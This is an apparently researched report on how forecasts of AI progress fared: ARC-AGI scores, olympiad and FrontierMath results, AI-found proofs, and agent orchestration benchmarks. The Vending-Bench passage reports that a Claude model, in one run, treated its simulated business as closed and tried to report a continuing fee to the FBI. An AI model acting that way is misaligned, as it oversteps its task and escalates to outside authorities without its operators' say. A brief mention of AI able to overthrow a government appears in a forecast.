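The last row matters because ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but the reported Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $48,000. A forecast with that limit would have to exclude the scores that made the news. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers up to $140 per session, typically for about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. Despite its score, Astra would have failed a standard that requires machines to be cheaper than people, as HLMI does.

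The contest result shows this may change soon. Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours, although helped by software designed for the contest.

The human baseline is as ambiguous as it is on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, because people who give up get nothing for the remaining levels and those who finish often need more actions than the baseline.

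By that estimate, GPT-5.6 with its reasoning preserved was still 10 points behind the average tester in July, and Astra was ahead in September with either harness. The comparison with Astra is only approximate because ARC Prize tested it on the 55 semi-private games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the public games as easier, but the testing policy describes them as harder. ARC Prize also compared Astra with people directly and found that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra plays these games at least as efficiently as most people, whichever average is right.

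### Moving the goalposts or measuring the gap?

| Benchmark | Released | First score of at least 85% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February to June 2026 | 11 to 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | Just over 5 months |

A skeptic could object that this never lets AI win. ARC Prize replies that the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, which is "definitionally a moving target". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and looks for skills AI still lacks.

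ARC Prize has a good defense against the charge that it changed its test after AI passed it. Chollet's team announced ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, long before o3 beat ARC-AGI-1, and had already started on a third benchmark when o3's result came out. In the post on that result, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to AGI, which ARC Prize had said many times that year. ARC Prize still publishes scores on the older puzzles, so anyone who predicted success on a particular version can check the result.

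Old puzzles also become less informative as models train on similar ones. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC-AGI uses, though the prompt had not mentioned them. The model had evidently trained on such puzzles or on material about them. A company can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. Some of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores may therefore reflect practice, which Chollet wanted to exclude. New puzzles would help, and ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the test roughly every year.

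But a replacement also makes the gap look larger than it is. Suppose there are 100 kinds of puzzle that people find easy and AI has mastered 99. A designer who wants a benchmark that AI fails will build it from the remaining kind, and AI will score close to zero. The score accurately measures that one weakness, but a reader could easily conclude that AI is nowhere near human reasoning. Readers could easily have drawn that conclusion from the scores below 1% in March 2026, which turned out to be partly due to the software that deleted the models' reasoning.

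How long a benchmark lasts is somewhat better evidence, since it reflects how quickly developers can fix a weakness once they know about it. That time has fallen from years to months, though three benchmarks aren't enough to fit a trend. It also depends on the start date used. ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones, and a program that learned which actions changed the screen scored 12.58% on the hidden games. Counting from the preview, ARC-AGI-3 lasted about 14 months, roughly as long as ARC-AGI-2. Spending on AI and companies' interest in the series also grew over the period.

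In a 2024 post, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion sets an end point for revising the tests, but nobody can prove that such tasks are impossible to create. A forecaster could make the idea testable by limiting the search: "By December 31, 2028, a named team with $2 million and one year will fail to create 50 games that most untrained people can finish but on which every publicly available AI scores below 10%." The team would have to publish the harness and the human results to avoid repeating the arguments over ARC-AGI-3.

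The next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, may not fit Chollet's test. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027, and that it will concern an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. If most people can do those tasks, a low AI score will reveal another difference between AI and people. If only a few inventive people can, the series will have moved from testing whether AI can learn like an ordinary person to testing whether it can invent like an exceptional one, and its scores will no longer settle forecasts about ordinary learning.

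## Forecasts about mathematics, from olympiads to open problems

Mathematicians have plenty of problems that require new ideas, and they can check a finished proof line by line, so a forecast about a particular problem is unusually easy to settle. Forecasters have predicted when AI would win gold at a school olympiad, solve expert-level problems with known answers, and prove things that nobody had proved before. AI did all three sooner than most forecasters expected, and their errors were largest for the hardest problems. They now disagree about whether the same will happen in AI research.

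### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points. A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four of them, but usually needs five. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, argued about how soon a machine could do it. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded their final probabilities:

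| Event at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | At least 16% |
| AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure |

Christiano had raised his forecast after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Some kinds of problem, such as geometry and inequalities in three variables, are hard for people but nearly mechanical for a computer, so AI might win gold in a lucky year without being able to solve the hardest problem. A commenter who had been on the jury of a similar contest said that in 2015, for example, a specialized program might have scored 35 points out of 42 while being far from able to solve problem 6.

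In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, with a Brier score of 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85, but he had also called the event unlikely. Christiano's 8% nearly matched the average forecast of the domain experts in the 2022 tournament. His other forecast did better, since neither system solved problem 6.

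Christiano had worked out in advance how much credibility he should lose if AI succeeded. Yudkowsky had given success twice the probability he had, so someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight. If AI had failed, the weights would have shifted only to 0.92 against 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor. A commenter thought a twofold shift was far too strong a reaction to a question neither man had studied for long, and Christiano largely agreed.

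Bettors on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, could keep updating their forecasts, which gave them a much better chance of being right. After Google announced a silver-medal result in July 2024, they gave AI a 69% chance of gold by the end of 2025. Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* lists the chance as 80% in April 2025, and it had fallen to 58% by June. On July 12, three days before the contest, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The forecast got worse as the contest approached, going from a Brier score of 0.04 in April to 0.30 in July, although one result can't show that 45% was unreasonable.

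Metaculus users were answering slightly different questions, about open-source and publicly available AI. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* had a median of July 2026 in October 2024, with half the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. A year later the question was still open because neither of the winning systems was open source, and the estimate was August 2026. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) had a median of December 2025 in March 2025. By October 2025 the median had moved seven months later, to July 2026, even though AI had just won gold, because the winners were experimental models and the next olympiad was not until the following summer.

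The medal was weaker evidence of progress than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If one of the five had been a little harder, the same systems might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won the bet. That doubt does not apply to the perfect scores of July 2026.

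### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 to test mathematics well beyond the olympiad. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes about a quarter of the problems as olympiad level, half as graduate level and a quarter as research questions that could take top mathematicians hours or days. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account of the project from a mathematician's side, the answer must be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, which rules out lucky guesses.

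The best models scored under 2% at launch. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recalls a feeling that the benchmark would be safe for years and that machines would not exceed 5%. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest honors in mathematics), called the problems "extremely challenging" in Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. Wolf (2025) reports that Tao predicted the research-level problems (Tier 3) would "resist AIs for several years". Epoch AI later added a harder Tier 4 of 50 problems and warned that some might remain unsolved by AI "for decades", as quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

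| Date | Best or leading score, Tiers 1–3 | Best score, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | Not yet released |
| December 2024 | 25.2% | Not yet released |
| July 2025 | | 6.3% |
| August 2025 | About 25% | |
| Fall 2025 | | 13% |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | |
| May 2026 | | 48% |
| June 2026 | 87% | 88% (revised version) |

AI passed 5% within weeks. Tao's prediction lasted longer, but not several years. By June 2026, AI had scored 87% on FrontierMath. Research-level problems make up a quarter of the benchmark, so even if AI had solved every easier problem, it must also have solved at least about half of these. Its score of 94% in September would require solving at least about three-quarters of them. The warning about Tier 4 may still prove right, because it covered only some of the problems and AI had yet to solve about one in eight.

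Progress was uneven enough to mislead forecasters in both directions. OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored about the same in Epoch AI's own tests eight months later. The testing conditions differed, but anyone comparing the two figures could have concluded that AI had stalled. AI Digest's respondents predicted the score for the end of 2025 to within a point. But on May 9, 2026, bettors in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 16% chance, up from 13% in February, that the year's best score would be 80% or higher. About a month later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%.

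Part of that last jump may come from the revised problems. The 48% in May was a record, set by a system with no limit on model calls. In June, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already available, also scored far above the old record, at about 75% on the revised version. The bettors' question allowed a revised version only if it was about as difficult as the original, which someone would have to judge.

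### Open problems

Mathematicians' forecasts about research were vaguer than their views on FrontierMath. Around the benchmark's launch, Epoch AI interviewed Tao, two other Fields medalists and an olympiad expert. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so". Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. He expected people and AI to collaborate for a long time first, and pointed out that models were bad at learning from a failed approach. Mathematicians publish their best proofs and not their mistakes, so models had few failed attempts to learn from.

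Less than two years later, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reported that AI had "already made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics". It cited the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of dots can be exactly one unit apart. Tao's forecast was therefore wrong if research means proving something new, but it could still come true if research also includes choosing worthwhile questions and developing theories. Borcherds' forecast, which has about eight years left, is ambiguous in the same way.

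Tao revised his expectations but was still too cautious. In mid-2026 he told Live Science that "in the next few years" AI would be able to sweep through the literature, trying thousands or even tens of thousands of conjectures. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that it was the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. Surveyed AI researchers had expected such a result around 2050, and that summer leading forecasters had given it a 5% chance of happening in 2026.

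*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 papers that OpenAI released at once in October. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Many results about the limits of approximate solutions depended on it. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the papers, but expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas.

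The Riemann hypothesis shows how little warning forecasters may get. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate. AI reached a proof in just over three months:

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| August 10 | Claude fails to prove the hypothesis, but raises the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2% |
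| By October 19 | AI proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the zeros within a narrower band than before but not on the line |
| November 20 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces a full proof found with Claude |

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) presented the August result as progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was reasonable, because even raising the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line to 100% would not have proved the hypothesis. The share is a limit over infinitely many zeros, so it allows exceptions, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false. A forecaster therefore couldn't have predicted a proof by extrapolating from the rise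 from 41.6% to 67.2%. The October result, covered in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), was a better warning, but it came only a month before the proof.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed the result the next day. Understanding the proof will take much longer, because Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) cites the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics succeeds when it helps people think more clearly. By that standard, the work has only started, because nobody has absorbed the proof yet.

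The proof also shows that forecasts about open problems need careful wording, even when nobody disputes the mathematics. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and that Claude supplied a crucial idea late in the argument. A Metaculus question, listed beside *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023), asks when an AI "operating independently" will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed outlet. Alpöge's guidance would probably disqualify the Riemann proof. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate, but it would not have counted on the day it was announced.

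### Will AI research follow?

In a 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. That November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

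Patel's argument starts from how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize Problem. He accepts that models have done best on precisely stated problems. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or discovering new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either.

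He then argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if no one can explain why. Trying many combinations of existing ideas would therefore help the company much more than it would help mathematicians. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which was published in 2017. He reports a friend's argument that researchers could have found it two years earlier by combining ideas they already had.

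Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that by August 2026 the model led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures support Patel's claim that AI is already speeding up this work, but they don't show how much faster research would go if AI led all of it.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that a "software-only singularity" will follow. In this scenario, AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems while the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, and the cycle lasts long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence is too weak for a higher estimate. Kokotajlo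 gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

That forecast may also have shortened. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that the Industrial Revolution depended on changes in farming, transportation, law and finance as well as on horsepower, and they expected AI to need similar changes around it. The 2040 date is only 14 years away, not 30, though the two figures may describe different milestones. The surprise in mathematics is also weaker evidence against Erdil than it first appears, because in 2025 he predicted that AI would master scientific reasoning before physical skills.

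### Do checkable answers explain the speed?

The disagreement depends partly on why AI improved so quickly at mathematics. If an AI has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. A proof checker can then pick out a correct proof with little computation, whereas without one, someone would have to choose among 500 plausible arguments. Developers can also use the checker to reward a model during training.

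AI researchers can also check whether a training method produces a better model, but the check can take a lot of computing power. If each test took a week on a large computing cluster, 500 tests on one cluster would take almost ten years. Researchers can test many ideas on small models first, but a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. Patel's comparison therefore works best for ideas that need little computing power to test, and a fixed supply of computing power would limit how many of the others researchers could test.

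Easy checking probably explains much of this, but not all of it. OpenAI's olympiad model wrote its 2025 proofs in ordinary language, and three former medalists graded them, so its success did not depend on a formal checker during the contest. However, METR found in November that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agreed with a reader who used AI at work every day and said he saw nothing like the predicted acceleration. Patel accepted that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness, and said it was wrong to think that GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

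Events in 2027 could help separate the two views:

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Which view it favors |
|---|---|
| AI leads nearly all research at a company, and models improve several times faster without much more computing power | Patel's |
| AI leads nearly all research, but progress still depends mainly on more computing power | Erdil's |
| AI keeps proving theorems, but people still have to choose which experiments to run | Erdil's |
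| AI can beat any game on the Steam store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed | Neither |

The last row is Erdil's own forecast for 2027. It tests his judgment, but Patel's forecast implies progress at least as fast, so if Erdil's came true, it would not favor one of them over the other. The clearest test of the checking explanation would be whether AI can invent a theory that mathematicians find worth developing, because no program can score that. But it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough, as the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed with Patel in June 2026.

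Christiano's timelines have shortened more than his 2022 post implied they would. He wrote there that an olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that by November 2026 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slowed development.

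## Forecasts about orchestration and long projects

Forecasts about orchestration are much harder to judge than forecasts about mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof, while a company that hands a project to an AI manager may wait months to learn whether the work was good. Several orchestration forecasts have reached their target dates since 2025. Most came true for a few well-equipped users, or by the forecaster's own measurements, but remain false or unproven for everyone else. In tests, AI does best on long projects when someone has specified the result exactly, and worst when it has to decide what is worth doing.

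### Five parts of managing a project

Suppose an AI has to move a company's payroll to new software with the help of several agents. Existing tests cover some parts of that job far better than others:

| Part | In the payroll project | How well tests cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Copy the staff records before running a trial payroll | Well, if the testers set the goal |
| Delegating | Give the records to one agent and the tax rules to another | In a few tests with helper agents |
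| Monitoring | Notice that the tax agent used last year's rates | Mostly where a program can check the work |
| Integrating | Find out that two agents stored dates differently | Well in software, poorly elsewhere |
| Choosing what to do next | Decide whether to repair a failed trial or postpone the launch | Rarely |

SwarmBench and MS-Eval, the tests with helper agents, measure delegation directly, but the testers decide what the team should produce.

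A project made entirely of easy steps can fail if it is poorly monitored. According to the company data that Naam analyzed, OpenAI's agents succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 12 minutes. If a project consists of ten such tasks, and success on one doesn't affect the others, an agent has an 11% chance of getting them all right. A manager who catches every failure and orders one retry of each raises the chance to 66%, but catching only half the failures raises it to just 28%.

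### Yegge's clusters and fleets

Kokotajlo wrote about teams of agents in 2021, but the programmer Steve Yegge (2025) gave much more specific dates in *Revenge of the junior developer*. He published the post in March 2025, when the coding agents he was describing were a few weeks old. He expected "agent clusters", in which one developer runs many agents in parallel, and then "fleets" of 100 or more agents. In a fleet, AI supervisors would look after groups of agents and call a person only when an agent got badly stuck.

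| Yegge's prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can run many agents at once | Third quarter of 2025 | True, but nearly true when he wrote it |
| Developers can run fleets through AI supervisors | Early 2026 | True for a few expert users |
| Developers become about five times as productive | End of 2025 | Very probably false for programmers in general |
| Fleets let a developer spend thousands of dollars a day | No separate date | True for some AI researchers by November 2026 |

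The first prediction was safe, since Yegge was already running two agents side by side and nudging each when it got stuck. The second was bolder, but fleets of agents existed by the time he had predicted. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described an experiment in which AI planners directed hundreds of coding agents. Yegge also built a fleet tool himself, which made his forecast easier to get right. O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code* describes the tool as an open-source orchestrator called Gas Town, with one agent managing the others.

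The spending forecast has held up well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At Yegge's 2025 price of about $10 an hour, that would pay for about 96 agents running day and night. Prices and models have changed since then, so the match with his figure of 100 may be a coincidence.

Yegge was wrong about productivity. He forecast a fivefold gain for ordinary developers, but even Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them, reported only a fourfold speedup in 2026, and METR's study of other programmers found far less. Yegge had conceded that all his dates might need another six months, but this forecast fails even with a mid-2026 deadline.

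*Predictions* (2026), a page on Yegge's own site, calls the fleet forecast a "provisional hit, still resolving". Claude compiled the page in June after collecting 716 predictions from his essays, and the page says that the two dozen it prints are not a random sample. One listed miss dates from the end of 2024, when Yegge ridiculed people who thought agents could take over all the work of dividing up software tasks. He changed his mind within about three months. In the spring of 2026, the summary of his talk *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode* (2026) still described businesses run by fleets of agents as something to come and said almost no organization was ready for them.

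### OpenAI's research intern

The top level of OpenAI's five-level scale is AI that can do the work of a whole organization, but the scale gives no date for it. The company has set dates for one kind of work, research. In the fall of 2025 it announced the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached that goal on time. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

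The definition doesn't state how often the intern must succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents failed more than half of the tasks that take a person only a few hours, so a judge who expects an intern to finish most assignments alone would reject OpenAI's claim. A judge could still accept it if they think interns normally need correcting along the way. No one else has had to decide which standard applies, because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result.

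The pace of improvement is clearer. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam found much slower growth between June and October when he required 80% success. Both findings could be right if agents are improving on long tasks but still making too many mistakes on short ones. The table also understates the gain if employees delegated harder work as the agents improved.

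The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Monitoring a training run is a narrower job than supervising other agents, though the two partly overlap because both require watching for problems.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, people at the company still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. The company describes the automated researcher as working under human supervision, so it could declare success in 2028 while people still make all those decisions. A stricter forecasting question would specify whether people or the AI must choose the experiments.

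### Three tasks from one person's job

Neither Yegge nor OpenAI gave probabilities. A writer at Epoch AI did in February 2026, after trying to get AI to do three pieces of the writer's own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) records the attempts and the forecasts:

| Task | Result in February | Chance of success by end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong numbers and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
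| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that rewriting it was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The third task takes a person about two hours of tedious copying and formatting. During one attempt, the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than 10,000 subscribers.

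These forecasts resolve on December 31, and only the writer can judge them, because success means producing work the writer would use. The 10% chance given to the website now looks too low. It was based partly on expecting AI to complete day-long software tasks half the time by December, and within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time. However, the website also needs correct numbers from a finicky simulation, and wrong numbers can go unnoticed until many people have used the site.

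The writer did not expect to be out of work once AI could do all three tasks. If AI learned to prepare good questions for a podcast, for instance, the hard part would then be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People who treat a job as a single task and forecast when AI will do it will tend to predict automation too early.

### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

A much larger rebuilding job had a better result. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch and METR developed together. A model must recreate one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original with any input, see the output and read the documentation. Its version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which it never sees while working.

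Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes a human engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks to do this without AI. That range includes the month-long tasks that Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach between 2028 and 2031. But their forecast was about succeeding on half of a varied set of such tasks, so one program isn't enough to test it.

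The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch, solving 56% of tasks. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs such as a calendar utility, according to Import AI (2026).

What counts as success here also depends on small rules. A task is solved only if the new program passes every test. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure command for editing dates, so officially no model had solved it. One run on a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The public leaderboard now stops each attempt after seven days, and Epoch AI warns that the leaderboard's scores are not comparable with those in the original paper. Anyone forecasting "the MirrorCode score" would have to specify which version they meant.

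The models had probably seen some of the original programs during training. Epoch screened for memorization and found that the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorized. Memorization may have helped, but it doesn't explain most of the result.

MirrorCode is strong evidence about planning and integration. A model can't translate the original piece by piece, so it has to design a structure for the whole program and keep thousands of lines consistent. MirrorCode provides no evidence about choosing goals, because the original program fully determines what the new one should do. The tests also do much of the monitoring, since the model can run the visible ones at any time. Epoch's harness gives the model a shell, a text editor and a testing tool, but the listed tools don't include one for creating helpers.

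### Paid projects and simulated shops

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game design and data analysis. The projects had taken freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human reviewers compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

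Soon afterward GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic office tasks. Someone who forecast that AI would match professionals at paid work by early 2026 could cite GDPval as evidence of success, and a critic could cite the Remote Labor Index in reply. Epoch's writer attributes the gap between such results to the need for benchmark tasks to be clean, self-contained, and quick to run repeatedly. The 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index is more than a year old and predates the models that did well on MirrorCode, so it is a poor guide to what agents could do in December 2026.

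Simulated businesses test skills closer to management. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But the model's results varied widely, and in one run it treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

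By that measure, AI was already better than a person at running a small business in early 2025. Later that spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave a newer Claude model a real shop in Anthropic's office, and it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost. Customers argued for discounts and asked for strange products, and Andon Labs employees had to restock the shelves. The answer to "Will an AI run a profitable business by 2026?" would therefore depend on whether a simulation counts, and a question about a real business would also need a rule about how much people may help.

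### When a team of agents helps

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took about 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could build Linux, although it relied on an existing compiler for one part of the startup code.

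The agents wrote the code with none of them in charge. Each picked the next obvious problem and left a note claiming it. This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing. When the agents turned to compiling Linux, a single enormous task, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. The project most needed a manager at this point, and it was a person, Carlini, who divided up the work. He had an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for faults in a different few.

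Cursor had also tried agents of equal rank. The agents reserved tasks by locking a shared file, and they held the locks so long that 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then separated planners, which created tasks, from workers, which carried them out, and hundreds of agents wrote a web browser in about a week. Outside programmers soon reported that the published code didn't compile, so the new structure had handled delegation better than integration.

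Demonstrations like these don't show whether one agent with the same budget would have done better. Researchers at Google and MIT compared 180 combinations of model, task and team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial questions that divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This agrees with MS-Eval, where helpers mostly benefited the weaker models.

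If single agents become good enough, developers may have less use for teams of them. Forecasts of how many agents developers will use, such as Yegge's forecast of fleets of 100, could then prove wrong.

### Designing tests and judging arguments

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at the leading companies.

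In November Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that depend on such choices. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, be hard enough to be informative and be practical to run, and no program can check all three. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

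Both tasks resemble parts of a manager's job. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth finding out, and scoring arguments means checking someone's work without an answer key.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas designs from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar was lower than what the staff would use. For forecasting, the change over the year matters more than the failure. A yes-or-no question about useful evaluations would have resolved "no" in both years and hidden the improvement. But the grades are verbal, so nobody can fit a reliable trend to them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell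 short.

### Why these forecasts are slow to settle

Timing people on a month-long project costs far more than paying ten people to try a puzzle game for an afternoon. That is why the human times for MirrorCode are estimates with an eightfold range and why Vending-Bench compared AI with one person. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), a commenter said that METR's existing tasks took several researcher-years to time, and that even that set was incomplete. Longer tasks would cost more and be less useful to forecasters, because most work that takes a person over 16 hours isn't self-contained. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that models had solved part of MirrorCode before its developers finished it.

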